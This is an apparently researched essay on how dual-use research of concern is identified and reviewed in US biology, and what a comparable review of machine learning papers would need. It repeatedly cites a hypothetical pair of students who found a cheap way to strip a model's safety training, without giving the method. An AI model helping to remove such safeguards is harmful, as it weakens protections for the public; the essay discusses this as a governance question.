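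The official accounts don't quite agree, even though there were only four cases. In 2023, GAO reported that the review group had found the 2019 project acceptable with additional precautions, and that NIH funded it after a revision removed the enhanced-pathogen work. According to HHS, the group found the enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed. The outcome was the same in both accounts, but HHS's suggests that the reviewers were stricter.

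*Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* surveyed American institutions, and 123 of 350 respondents (35%) said their workplace conducted what they considered to be DURC. The share was 43% at public institutions, 27% at private non-profit ones and 18% at private companies. These figures cannot replace an official count, because they reflect respondents' own judgements and several respondents may have worked at the same place. They do suggest that people close to the research think DURC is fairly common.

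The same survey found that institutions with larger biosafety teams were more likely to report DURC. This may be because institutions with dangerous work hire more staff to manage it, or because larger teams notice more of it.

### Two disputes over unreferred research

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University posted a preprint about a coronavirus they had made by combining part of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the pandemic virus. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice they infected. The health news site STAT reported that the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had not known about the experiment in advance. An official at the institute said the researchers' grant applications had not mentioned this kind of work and that the institute would have wanted to discuss it.

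The university replied that it had met all its obligations. Its biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had approved the research, and the university had paid for the experiments itself, using NIAID money only for tools and techniques that the team also used elsewhere. It also denied that the work was gain-of-function research, arguing that the hybrid was less dangerous than the early strain it came from, which had killed all the mice.

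Whether the hybrid counts as enhanced depends on which virus it is compared with. It was less lethal to mice than the early strain but much more lethal than Omicron, which had caused only mild illness in them. A critic could reasonably say the work enhanced Omicron, and the university could just as reasonably say it weakened the early strain. The 2017 framework had no clear rule for which comparison to use.

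No coronavirus was on the 2014 agent list, so the researchers had no duty to flag the work as possible DURC. Under the 2017 framework, NIAID decided which experiments to refer, but it could not refer one it did not know about. The 2026 policy partly closes this gap by requiring institutions that receive federal life sciences funding to report each year any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work they fund from other sources. However, an annual report may arrive after the experiment is over.

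The other dispute concerns bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which NIH funded through the American non-profit EcoHealth Alliance. In an October 2021 letter to Congress, NIH said it had reviewed the research plan and decided that the 2017 framework did not apply, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people. As a precaution, NIH had required EcoHealth to report any large increase in viral growth. In one experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than those infected with the original. NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report this immediately. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in April 2018.

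U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* is based on documents that the campaign group obtained by suing NIH. In one email, a committee member wrote that a change involving "just one gene" should be acceptable. A line from one email is weak evidence of how the whole committee reasoned, and the group that published it has taken a side in the dispute. But if the member meant this as a general rule, it was a poor one, because the number of genes changed is a weak predictor of how dangerous the result will be.

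In the Boston case, the funder lacked information that the researchers had. In the Wuhan case, the funder had the plan, but its staff had to predict what the altered viruses would do and rely on the grant holder to tell them if they were wrong. A more honest or better trained researcher would not have settled either dispute, because the people involved also disagreed about what the rules covered.

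### What a low count can mean

Four referrals in seven years could equally mean that hardly anybody proposed such dangerous work or that agencies failed to recognise it. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* examines the same question for dual-use review in general. Three British funders, for example, began screening grant applications for potential misuse in 2005, but little became public about how anyone made these assessments in practice.

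HHS already has counts for each stage of DURC review. If it published them, outsiders could see where most projects drop out. A large drop between "uses a listed agent" and "may produce a listed effect" would suggest either that most of the work is routine or that researchers are reluctant to predict those effects. To find out which, independent experts would need to read a random sample of the proposals that researchers had marked as out of scope, ideally without knowing the researchers' answers.

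Reviewers could also search several years of federally funded articles for the listed outcomes and check whether anyone had flagged those projects at the time. They would miss unpublished work, but they would catch experiments that the original proposals had not mentioned, which an audit of proposals cannot do. Another useful test would be to give the same proposals to several universities. If their answers differed widely, the low count would reflect local habits more than the amount of hazardous research.

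### How much a 25% audit would catch

In this invented example, researchers submit 1,000 proposals in a year, 10 of which are in scope. The researchers flag four of the 10 and sign negative attestations for the other 996 proposals, six of them mistakenly. The independent body audits a random 25% of the 996, or 249 proposals, and its auditors make no errors.

Each mistaken attestation has a one in four chance of being in the sample, so on average the audit finds 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 of them. Together with the four that researchers flagged, the system catches 5.5 of the 10 on average:

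4 + (0.25 × 6) = 5.5

| Share audited | Missed projects found, on average | Total caught out of 10 | Chance that the audit finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 4.3 | 74% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 4.6 | 53% |
| 25% | 1.5 | 5.5 | 18% |

Even at the maximum rate, nearly half the relevant projects are missed, and the auditors have to read about 166 proposals for each relevant one they find. They would do better by concentrating on proposals with obvious warning signs, such as work on flu transmission. Real auditors also make mistakes. If they recognised only half the in-scope proposals they read, they would find 0.75 on average, and the total would fall to 4.75.

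The random audit can also help estimate how many projects researchers miss. If an audit of a quarter of the files finds two mistakes, that suggests there are about eight in all. One year's result would be very rough, since an audit of that size has an 18% chance of finding nothing even if six projects slipped through. Several years of results, or results from many more proposals, would give a much better estimate. This would be the first good evidence on whether self-identification works, but the policy doesn't require the review body to publish it. The body's annual public report has to cover only its recommendations to agencies.

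### What machine learning authors write about their own papers

Machine learning conferences have tried something similar. For its 2020 meeting, NeurIPS required every submission to include a statement of broader impact that covered possible harms as well as benefits. The organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of this statement. They later reported that about 9% of submissions had no such section and that most of the others had a statement of around 100 words, which is enough to mention a danger but hardly enough to analyse it.

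For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 statements and sorted them by how specific and certain the writers were and what kind of effect they described. Bias, privacy, jobs and the environment came up repeatedly. These are real concerns, but dual-use review is about deliberate misuse.

For *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst and colleagues (2022) built a dataset of the statements in all of the roughly 1,900 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2020. They concluded that a requirement like this needs the right incentives, clear guidance and openness about how organisers use the answers. The same could be said of DURC review. Neither study could establish how many authors overlooked a serious risk, because nobody had independently assessed the same papers for misuse.

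In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory impact statement with a checklist. Authors had to state whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society, and could answer "no" or "not applicable". Later versions also covered safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu and colleagues, 2022) analysed 231 impact statements from the 2021 conference and the public ethics reviews, looking at how far authors accepted responsibility for preventing harm or assigned it to others. An author can identify a risk correctly and still leave others to prevent it, which cannot be seen from a count of flagged papers.

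*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) examined 10,405 checklist responses from natural language processing conferences and found that authors reported more details of their experiments after the checklist was introduced. Papers with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted. That incentive helps when "yes" means that the authors have described their methods properly. But answering "yes" to a question about misuse means admitting that the work could be misused, which could delay the paper or get it rejected, so there is no reason to expect the same improvement.

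In a 2024 trial covering 234 papers, NeurIPS let authors use a language model to check their answers to the checklist. Most of those who responded to a survey found it useful, but the researchers running the trial also showed that authors could improve their scores by inventing justifications. This kind of automated check can assess whether an answer sounds complete, but it is little help if the author has left out the dangerous part of the work.

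NeurIPS relies partly on authors to identify ethical problems, but its ordinary reviewers can also refer a paper for a separate ethics review. In 2020, 13 of more than 9,000 submissions went through this review, and the organisers rejected four on ethical grounds. In 2021, after the organisers had set up a larger process with published guidelines, reviewers flagged 265 of about 9,100 submissions, which raised the share from roughly 0.1% to 2.9%. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the 2020 organisers had filtered the reviewers' concerns before sending papers on. Most of the increase must still have come from changes in how people looked for problems, since machine learning research can't have become twenty times more troubling in a year. Many of the flags concerned matters such as privacy and consent rather than misuse.

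The two doctoral students who removed a model's safeguards would easily recognise that their paper describes an attack, since that is its subject. Self-identification should work reasonably well for papers like theirs, provided that the penalty for answering "yes" isn't too great. But a researcher who developed a cheaper training method could honestly tick "not applicable", and so could the developer of a drug-discovery model who had never considered that it could be used to design poisons. A conference could find out how often this happens more easily than a biology funder could, because it already has the finished papers. It would only need to pay specialists to read a few hundred papers chosen at random from those marked "not applicable".

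## The committees that carry out the review

Once a researcher or her university decides that a project needs a closer look, a committee reviews it. The institutional biosafety committee (IBC) asks whether staff can do the experiment without infecting themselves or letting anything escape, and the institutional review entity (IRE) asks whether somebody else could use the results to do harm.

The two answers often differ. A team that grows a deadly virus to test a disinfectant needs strict containment but will probably learn nothing of use to an attacker. Another team, working in a laboratory where an accident is very unlikely, might study how a microbe evades a vaccine and end up with a method that nobody should publish without some thought.

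The 2014 policy let universities assign dual-use review to a new body or an existing one, such as their biosafety committee. According to *Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), from the White House science office (OSTP), 12 of the 19 comments on using the biosafety committee called it less of a burden than creating another committee. Some biosafety committees were already doing a form of dual-use review. Four respondents opposed the idea or wanted to know more, because they worried that members might lack the expertise to judge misuse and that the extra work would slow down both kinds of review. There appears to be no national count of how many universities gave both kinds of review to one committee.

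### Who sits on them

| | Biosafety committee | Review entity, 2026 policy | Federal review body, 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | Five | Five | Not stated |
| Expertise | Safety of the research under review | Life sciences | A long list of fields, including security |
| Outsiders | At least two local people with no tie to the institution | Encouraged | Not mentioned |
| What the public sees | Minutes | No publication required | Annual report on recommendations |

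Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* that the two outsiders on a biosafety committee represent the surrounding community and its environment. This makes sense because neighbours would bear some of the consequences of an escape. Under the NIH Guidelines, a member who works on a project or has a direct financial interest in it may answer the committee's questions but may not help decide whether to approve it.

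Since June 2025, NIH has also required these committees to publish the minutes of new meetings, a change reported by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. Some committees were fairly open before that. The University at Buffalo's committee invites the public to meetings, given enough notice, according to its *Institutional Biosafety Committee* page. It closes only the parts that deal with privileged information, such as technical details of grant applications not yet funded.

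Review entities work more privately. The U.S. government requires members to have no conflict of interest with the research under review, and tells universities to protect sensitive information, for example with non-disclosure agreements. People who live near a laboratory need to know what is in it, but a detailed record of how someone could misuse an experiment might help a person who wanted to try. That is a good reason for privacy, but privacy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the members reasoned well.

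In 2014, officials wanted the review committee to include people who understood biosecurity. The 2026 policy asks for at least five members who know enough about the life sciences to review the work, and only encourages universities to add local people and members of the biosafety committee. A university could apparently appoint only virologists who have never had to consider how a criminal could use a paper.

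### A protocol in front of both committees

Suppose a microbiologist wants to alter a gene in an animal virus to learn how the virus evades the immune system. She starts by sending the biosafety committee a description of the work, her assessment of the risks and the level of containment she thinks it needs. At William & Mary, a university in Virginia, she has to submit these at least four weeks before a meeting, or the committee won't consider them until the next one.

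Members of an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) check whether a researcher's staff have the right training and supervision, whether the rooms and protective equipment are adequate, and what everyone will do after a spill. They can require stricter containment or a different procedure, or withhold approval. Riskier experiments may not start without approval, but the NIH Guidelines let some low-risk work begin as soon as the researcher has notified the committee. A few kinds of experiment also go to NIH's director. According to the University of South Alabama's *IBC Review* page, its committee also inspects registered laboratories every year and reports significant accidents and violations to university officials and NIH.

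None of this deals with misuse. If the altered virus might fall under the 2026 policy, she and the review entity write an initial analysis before she applies. If an agency wants to fund the project, they write a fuller assessment and a risk mitigation plan, which the agency passes to the federal review body. Once the work begins, the review entity checks at least once a year that she is following the plan. It can change the plan only with the agency's approval.

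Under the 2026 policy, the entity's members send their findings to the agency, which decides whether to fund the proposal. The policy gives them no explicit veto, but in practice they could probably stop most proposals they disliked, because a university official must certify every application and would be unwise to do so over their objections.

The committees also draft their assessments with the researcher they are reviewing. Two institutions with existing review systems told OSTP that involving researchers more closely had improved compliance and shown where people needed training. This is plausible, and the researcher knows things that the members don't. But the conflict-of-interest rule covers committee members but not the researcher, and people who have spent weeks helping to draft an assessment may find it hard to conclude that the project shouldn't go ahead.

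### The federal review body

The 2026 policy puts one independent third-party review body above the local ones. Under the 2014 policy, officials could convene an advisory group such as the NSABB for an especially difficult case. Now, if an agency wants to fund any project that might be dangerous gain-of-function research, the project has to go to the new body.

Its required expertise is much broader than a university's. The list includes:

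- molecular biology, microbiology and clinical medicine;
- biosafety, biosecurity, biodefence and the select-agent rules;
- cybersecurity, law enforcement and national security;
- medical countermeasures for people and animals;
- ethics, public health policy, and preparedness for health and agricultural emergencies.

The body must also let law enforcement, intelligence and defence agencies, and the State Department contribute what they know. This fixes a weakness in local review, because a university committee has no access to classified information about who might want a dangerous pathogen. The list of fields does not include artificial intelligence or machine learning, though the members can add other relevant fields.

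The review body is only partly independent. The funding agencies set it up, and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts. It has to provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but the policy doesn't make clear whether the public will see the names. The members should be fairly independent of any one researcher or university, but they will be less independent of the government, which wants some of this research done for its own purposes. They also only make recommendations, and the agency that wanted to fund the project makes the final decision.

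### The record of the local committees

Congress was already asking about biosafety committees when GAO's *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987) went to the House science committee. The harshest evidence came in 2004, when the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked several hundred committees for their minutes. It reported that many supplied nothing useful and that some were inactive. The group wanted much tighter control of the research these committees oversaw, so it was not a neutral auditor.

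But others found similar problems. Margaret Race, an ecologist who worked with NASA, analysed four or five years of survey data from hundreds of research institutions. *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, Stanford University's announcement of her talk, describes serious and continuing failures to follow the NIH Guidelines and an immediate need to improve or replace the system. NIH seems to have known that record-keeping was poor, since an archived list of its documents shows that it issued guidance on minutes in May 2004, a reminder about compliance that December and further guidance on minutes in 2007.

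NIH also gave committees a checklist for assessing themselves, first published in 2009 and revised as *IBC Self-Assessment* (2014). A conscientious committee could learn a lot from it, though inactive committees presumably wouldn't use it.

Most of this evidence concerns biosafety. There is less evidence on misuse, but the 2024 survey in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* contains some clues. Of the 295 respondents who described how they divided their time, 205 spent all or most of it on biosafety and only 17 spent all or most of it on biosecurity. About 20% of respondents from one-person teams said their institution reviewed experiments that the official dual-use policy didn't cover, compared with 66% from teams of four. On average, respondents rated the policy's effectiveness at reducing risk at 2.80 out of 5.

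In the same survey, respondents from at least 49 institutions said their workplace did research that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, yet only three institutions had submitted such research for federal review. Some of the work may have been privately funded, and some respondents probably defined the category more loosely than the government did. The government may also have missed a great deal. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, but none of them suggests that institutions and officials shared a clear idea of what they were looking for.

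Some variation between committees is expected. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, a national benchmarking survey, attributes the vast differences between committees to equally vast differences in the size and needs of their institutions. These institutional differences can explain why a medical school has more staff than a small college, but they don't justify committees reaching different conclusions about the same experiment.

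### Attempts to improve them

In September 2025, NIH announced that it would modernise biosafety oversight and reduce administrative requirements for some low-risk work. It then held six regional listening sessions, the last in February 2026. ABSA International (2026), the biosafety profession's association, surveyed its members and sent recommendations in March.

The resulting draft of August 2026 would also make committees' work easier to inspect. It came with a template for minutes, according to NIH's *News & Announcements* page, which set 19 October as the deadline for comments. A timeline from NIH (2026) placed the final policy in autumn 2026. NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) shows that institutions would have to report compliance violations at every level of containment, including research that went ahead without committee approval. If NIH adopts these changes and publishes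 the totals, outsiders could finally see how often researchers bypass their committees, though they would still learn very little about how well anyone judges misuse.

In its 2023 response to a government consultation, *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research*, the Washington think tank Institute for Progress argued that institutions should identify dual-use research themselves instead of leaving this to the lead researcher. It proposed that NIH check a subset of their reviews for completeness, publish good examples and carry out spot audits, with anonymised findings that other institutions could learn from. Committees would also share a digital risk questionnaire modelled on the Dutch government's Dual-Use Quickscan.

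These ideas would take little effort, and most seem worth trying. A shared questionnaire would at least ensure that different committees considered the same risks, though they could still weigh them differently, and a check for completeness would pass a fully completed form even if its judgement was bad. The think tank saw part of this problem and wanted NIH to replace vague phrases with numerical thresholds where it could, perhaps with help from a team of forecasters. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that AI tools could find similar past cases for a committee to compare. This would help only if the earlier committees had judged those cases correctly, and Hosseini and colleagues insist that people must still make the decision.

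### The case for local knowledge

Defenders of local committees can reply that some of the unevenness is appropriate. Hosseini and colleagues point out that institutions differ in their facilities, funding and tolerance of risk, so a plan that suits one may be wrong for another. A local member may also know things that a federal panel would not learn from reading the protocol, such as that the ventilation in a certain building is unreliable or that a laboratory has just lost its most experienced technician.

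Members' local knowledge is a strong argument for biosafety committees and a weaker one for review entities. A virus would escape from a particular room, so it helps to know the building. That knowledge doesn't help predict the misuse of a published method, which will probably happen somewhere the committee has never seen. Familiarity may even hurt, since members have to judge the work of colleagues they see regularly.

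The German Ethics Council recommended national legislation on dual-use research, but the country's national academy of sciences and main research funder preferred to rely on scientists' self-control and to widen the remit of research ethics committees. *The dual use of research ethics committees* criticizes the second plan's reliance on self-governance.

The evidence doesn't settle the matter. Zhang (2026), in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, recommends institutional screening as one of the first things a country should put in place, but classes the support for it as "consensus-based", meaning that authoritative frameworks agree on it. For laboratory risk management, the review could also draw on empirical studies. It is disappointing that the evidence for screening is still so limited after more than a decade of dual-use committees.

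### What a machine learning committee would need

A machine learning committee would have even less use for local knowledge, because a downloaded model behaves the same way anywhere. It would need several kinds of expert working together. In the case of the two students who found a cheap way to strip a model of its safety training, a machine learning researcher could test whether the method works on other models. Someone with a security background could judge which criminals or governments lack such a method now and what they might do with it. If the worry is that the altered model could help with a biological attack, a biologist would have to read its answers. But the biologist couldn't give a reliable opinion until the machine learning researcher had obtained the best answers the model can produce.

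Different papers would need different specialists, such as a toxicologist for a drug-discovery model or a hacking expert for a tool that finds software flaws. A committee with a few permanent members and a large pool of consultants would therefore probably suit the field better than one with five fixed members.

The committee would also have to see work before its release. A draft paper might be enough in some cases, but in others the members would need the code and either the model's weights or a way to query it. Otherwise they would depend on the authors' account of the danger, as the NSABB largely did with the H5N1 manuscripts. Companies will reasonably worry about trade secrets. Non-disclosure agreements like those the 2026 biology policy suggests could help, as could letting reviewers test a model on the company's own servers, but each additional person with access would still add to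 the risk of a leak.

Independence may be the hardest requirement to meet. The biology rules bar members from deciding on research in which they have a conflict of interest, but most members still work for the university whose research they review. That may be tolerable when the university stands to lose one grant, but an employee who wants to delay the release of a new model faces much more pressure at a company that has spent heavily on it.

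Medicine offers a precedent for review outside the researcher's employer. Institutional review boards, which protect the human subjects of research, are mostly based at universities, but some are independent organisations. According to GAO, the independent boards' share of reviews of certain investigational drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. So outside review can work on a large scale, at least administratively. It doesn't remove every conflict of interest, because a board that depends on fees has a reason to please its customers.

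Conference ethics reviewers are another option, since they don't work for the authors' employer and their chairs can reject a paper. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), a study of what happens to papers after an ethics flag, reports that ICLR's chairs screened 190 flagged papers in 2023. In 2021, NeurIPS accepted several papers on conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds. However, these reviewers often see a paper only after it has been posted as a preprint.

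### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has tried a system closer to biology's. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the first year of its Ethics and Society Review, a panel that considers the effects of AI research on society. They created it partly because the boards that protect human subjects often decline to review AI projects and, under federal rules, are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying new knowledge.

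The panel has power over projects because a large AI institute at Stanford, which awards research grants, agreed not to release funds until a project had completed the review. Applicants add a statement, usually a page or more, describing the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and how the project's design will reduce them. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require a plan for dealing with it. The institute judges scientific merit first and sends the panel only the proposals it wants to fund.

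At least two panellists read each proposal, one from roughly the same field and one with a different perspective. They rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the whole panel discusses the most worrying cases. The first comments sent to researchers are anonymous, to protect relations between colleagues. Researchers whose projects raise serious concerns have to reply, sometimes more than once. The panel can recommend against funding as a last resort, but the institute makes the final decision.

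In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. In 26 of the 35 small projects, panellists raised an ethical issue that the researchers had missed. This is the most useful result for judging whether self-identification is enough, although most of the new issues had nothing to do with misuse. Dual use came up in ten of the researchers' statements and in the panel's comments on eight projects.

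One of those projects involved models that interpret remote-sensing data for environmental purposes. The researchers warned that authoritarian governments might use the models for mass surveillance, but argued that such governments already had the data to build their own. The panellists objected that naming a malicious use does nothing to prevent it, and questioned whether these governments would find other data more attractive. They suggested finding out how people in each area were already being watched, then let the project through without requiring a reply. The decision may have been right, but it shows how lenient the process could be even when the panel doubted the main argument for safety.

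Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects, and 23 replied. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. In interviews covering 15 projects, only four people could point to a concrete change, though six more were at an early stage and expected the experience to affect their work. One said the panel's concerns were about data collection, which was already finished. Several wanted more guidance, including help judging how serious a risk was.

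The enthusiasm is encouraging but calls for some caution. The panel supported every project, so nobody in the survey had lost a grant because of the review. Some researchers had applied to the programme partly because it included an ethics review. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they had not measured participants' attitudes beforehand and relied on self-reports. They did have outside researchers conduct the interviews, which should have made it easier for participants to complain.

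The Stanford experiment left most of the difficult parts of dual-use review untested. Nobody checked whether a second panel would agree about the same proposals, or whether the panel would find a danger deliberately hidden in one. The panellists came from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and political science, with no stated requirement for security expertise. They reviewed plans rather than finished models, and the first-year results couldn't show whether researchers later kept their promises. The panellists also worked at a university that had agreed to hold its own grants during the review, and they never had to tell a company that a model it had already built was too dangerous to release.

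## Review at the proposal stage or before publication

Stanford's panel read research plans, while the NSABB read finished manuscripts on H5N1. Reviewers who see a plan can prevent an experiment, but they have to guess what the experiment will show. Once a manuscript is written, they know the result but can influence little except who reads the details. Biology's policies therefore provide for several reviews of the same project. Machine learning researchers, however, can finish a project in less time than a biology committee takes to hold its first meeting about one.

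### What reviewers know and what they can still prevent

| When review happens | What reviewers know | What they can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The aim, the methods and what experts expect | The experiment itself |
| Unexpected result | Early evidence of a danger, perhaps unconfirmed | Further experiments, and the spread of the result beyond the team |
| Before a preprint | The full result and how the authors describe it | Public release of the details |
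| At the journal or conference | The same, plus the opinions of peer reviewers | Publication there, and the release of anything not yet public |

At the proposal stage, the 2026 policy sets a target for the new federal body to make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving its materials, "to the extent practicable". It sets no deadline for the full assessment and mitigation plan that the researcher and her university must write first. Under the 2024 policy, a university had 90 days to send in a plan after it decided that a project was in scope, and the funding agency then had a 90-day target of its own. If both had used all their time, the researcher would have waited about six months.

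Agency heads can request a review within 30 days if the work is critical to national security or necessary for responding to a declared health or agricultural emergency. Oddly, they can do so only if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks, and judging that is much of the reviewers' job. In an emergency, the 2024 U.S. policy would have let a cabinet secretary suspend review of all research on a particular agent for 180 days at a time. A quick review seems better than a suspension, because scientists in a hurry are more likely to overlook something.

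Reviewers can also consider publication when they review a proposal. When HHS began its special reviews of H5N1 proposals in 2013, one criterion was that the researchers expected to share the information broadly so that global health would benefit, according to the National Academies. In the 2024 policy, the corresponding criterion for pandemic research was that scientists would communicate the results "responsibly". Under the older wording, a project failed if its results would be too dangerous to share, so the government could turn it down instead of arguing about a manuscript several years later.

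The 2026 policy's provisions for the journal stage are mostly suggestions. Editors "could consider" stricter review of manuscripts that describe potential dangerous gain-of-function research. Authors must describe their precautions and the status of their university's review in a cover letter only if the journal advises them to identify such research there. Under the 2012 policy, agencies could ask for voluntary redactions as part of a mitigation plan. The White House science office told the National Academies in June 2017 that no agency had reported asking for any. Earlier reviews may have dealt with the problems, or nobody may have wanted to repeat the H5N1 dispute, which had delayed two papers for months.

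### The duty to halt

A harmless proposal can lead to an alarming result, so both recent policies require researchers to stop work when a result changes the assessment. Under the 2024 policy, they could not resume until the agency had approved a mitigation plan. They also had to send progress reports on research already in scope, once a year for Category 1 and twice a year for Category 2.

Under the 2026 policy, the response depends on the danger. If a project that the federal body has not reviewed starts to look like *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher should halt it, analyse the risks and benefits with her university's review entity and inform the agency. The policy sets no deadline for this notice. If the work may actually meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, she must halt immediately and notify the agency, the review entity and the university's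 designated contact within 24 hours.

Suppose a virologist sees an altered virus growing in cells it was not supposed to infect. The virus could really have changed, or a colleague could have mislabelled a dish. Normally she would repeat the experiment before telling anyone. But the policy applies when research "may" meet the definition, and repeating the experiment would mean continuing the work she is supposed to halt. She should therefore report the result, even though it could turn out to be a mistake. An early warning is worth the risk of a false alarm if officials treat false alarms kindly, but if they don't, researchers will learn to be less curious about strange results.

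The government doesn't specify when the 24 hours begin. They presumably start when the researcher recognises the problem, so a slow or reluctant researcher gets more time. The policy allows penalties for failing to recognise dangerous research, which should discourage deliberate delay but can't make a researcher recognise a danger she doesn't understand.

Halting the work can't undo what the team has learned. The Australian scientists who altered mousepox would still have known that their virus overcame immunity. But a halt would have brought other people into the decision before the team did more experiments or wrote a paper.

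This part of biology's system doesn't depend on a grant proposal, which makes it promising for machine learning. The two students who removed a model's safeguards could stop as soon as they saw that their method worked on a second, more capable model. They would lose little by stopping, since they have no animals to feed and can save their files. They could usually repeat the test safely by keeping the altered model on one computer, so they would often need to halt only the release of their results. But they have no one to notify. A university could name someone to receive such reports, but that person would need enough technical knowledge to judge the result, or at least to know whom to call.

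### Preprints and the loss of the last checkpoint

Journals used to be the final checkpoint before biology papers became public, but many biologists now post preprints first. The field's main server, bioRxiv, opened in 2013, and a sister server for medical research, medRxiv, followed in 2019. Staff and volunteer scientists screen bioRxiv submissions for plagiarism, non-scientific content and material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk, which usually takes a day or two. Screening at medRxiv is slower and stricter, partly because patients and doctors might act on a bad paper. Its screeners look for dual-use research, among other things.

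These checks are better than nothing, but the screeners have very little time and see only what the authors wrote. Boston University's hybrid coronavirus paper was already on bioRxiv when the public argument about the experiment began. The screeners may have judged it correctly, but a two-day check can't replace a committee review that takes several weeks. An author whose paper fails the check can also post it elsewhere.

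In *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (2022), Oxford researchers James Smith and Jonas Sandbrink argued that preprints could undermine attempts to reduce risk at the publication stage, and that open code, data and protocols could make some dangerous work easier to repeat. They wanted science to remain open, but for the small set of risky research they suggested repositories with controlled access and more oversight early in a project. They saw preregistration as an opportunity for this oversight, because someone could assess the risks of a scientist's plan when she records it before starting.

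The argument about timing is convincing because preprints weaken every safeguard that depends on an editor. Preregistration is less certain to help. It works best for studies with a fixed design, but much exploratory biology and most machine learning research change direction as results come in. It also helps only if someone reads the plan, and a public plan for a hazardous experiment could itself give readers harmful ideas.

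The U.S. government's 2026 policy refers to "publication outlets" and "journals" but never mentions preprint servers. A preprint server could count as a publication outlet, but the suggestion that editors apply more than ordinary peer review makes little sense for a server that has no peer review. A mitigation plan can require a researcher to inform a journal before she submits a manuscript, but a plan that omitted preprints would leave an obvious gap.

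This gap is normal in machine learning. If arXiv's moderators began to screen for misuse, authors determined to publish could still put a PDF on GitHub next to their code. Screening on one server would mainly stop authors who had overlooked a danger and were willing to listen, though they may be a large share of the authors worth reaching.

### The same review on two calendars

The dates below are invented. The virologist's dates roughly follow NIH's usual grant calendar and assume the new federal review body is working by then. The students' dates fit a fast but ordinary machine learning project.

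| Step | Virologist | Two students |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal to a funder | 5 February 2027 | None |
| Merit review | June and July 2027 | None |
| 90-day federal review | 1 August to 30 October 2027 | None |
| Work begins | 1 December 2027 | 11 January 2027 |
| First clear result | Spring 2029 | 18 January 2027 |
| Complete draft | September 2029 | 15 February 2027 |
| Preprint | 5 October 2029 | 22 February 2027 |
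| Journal or conference decision | Spring 2030 | September 2027 |

The virologist's project takes 973 days from proposal to preprint, so a 90-day review is about 9% of that time. The review delays her by less than that, because she would have spent most of those 90 days waiting for her award anyway. If she gets an unexpected result in 2029, a pause then will hurt more, because she will have staff to pay and experiments under way.

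The students need 42 days from first idea to preprint. A 90-day review that began with the idea would end on 11 April, seven weeks after they would otherwise have posted the paper. A review that began with the complete draft would end on 16 May, which could be too late for a conference with a deadline in early May. Missing one large conference can mean waiting months for the next. The students could submit the paper confidentially during the review, but only if the reviewers allowed it and the students didn't post the preprint.

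Some projects don't fit the pattern. Purely computational biology can move as fast as machine learning, and building a new dataset for training models may take a year. The Boston University experiment was done in a laboratory but had no federal proposal of its own. Whether a project includes a waiting period in which it could be reviewed matters more than how long the project takes.

### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

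The models that machine learning papers rely on also change during a review. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one capability index. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. That was the first of 17 changes of leader by June 2026, and the median leader since then has lasted about seven weeks. Only two of the 17 new leaders, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, led for more than 90 days, although the latest was still ahead when Epoch counted.

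Some of these changes were tiny. Epoch names a new leader whenever the top score rises, even if the difference is within the margin of error, so some leads would last longer if it counted only clear improvements. The index ranks models, so it can't measure how quickly researchers produce new methods, but it does suggest how long a reviewer's tests stay current. If a committee decides in January that an attack is tolerable because the best model it works on is too weak to do much harm, the committee might need to reconsider by March.

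The most striking example of volume comes from mathematics, where OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026 that an unreleased model had largely written. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results, which came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. An average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The model's claimed solution to part of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, took 88 hours, plus 17 to formalise and check it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The total of 105 hours is less than a twentieth of a 90-day review.

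One expert spending a working day on each manuscript would need about three years to review them all. Proposal review would be no easier, because a committee approving each problem in advance would have had to read roughly 4,000 and would have spent most of its effort on problems that led to no manuscript. With research of this kind, reviewers would have to approve the whole evaluation, including its subject and its rules for handling the output, before anyone could know what it would find.

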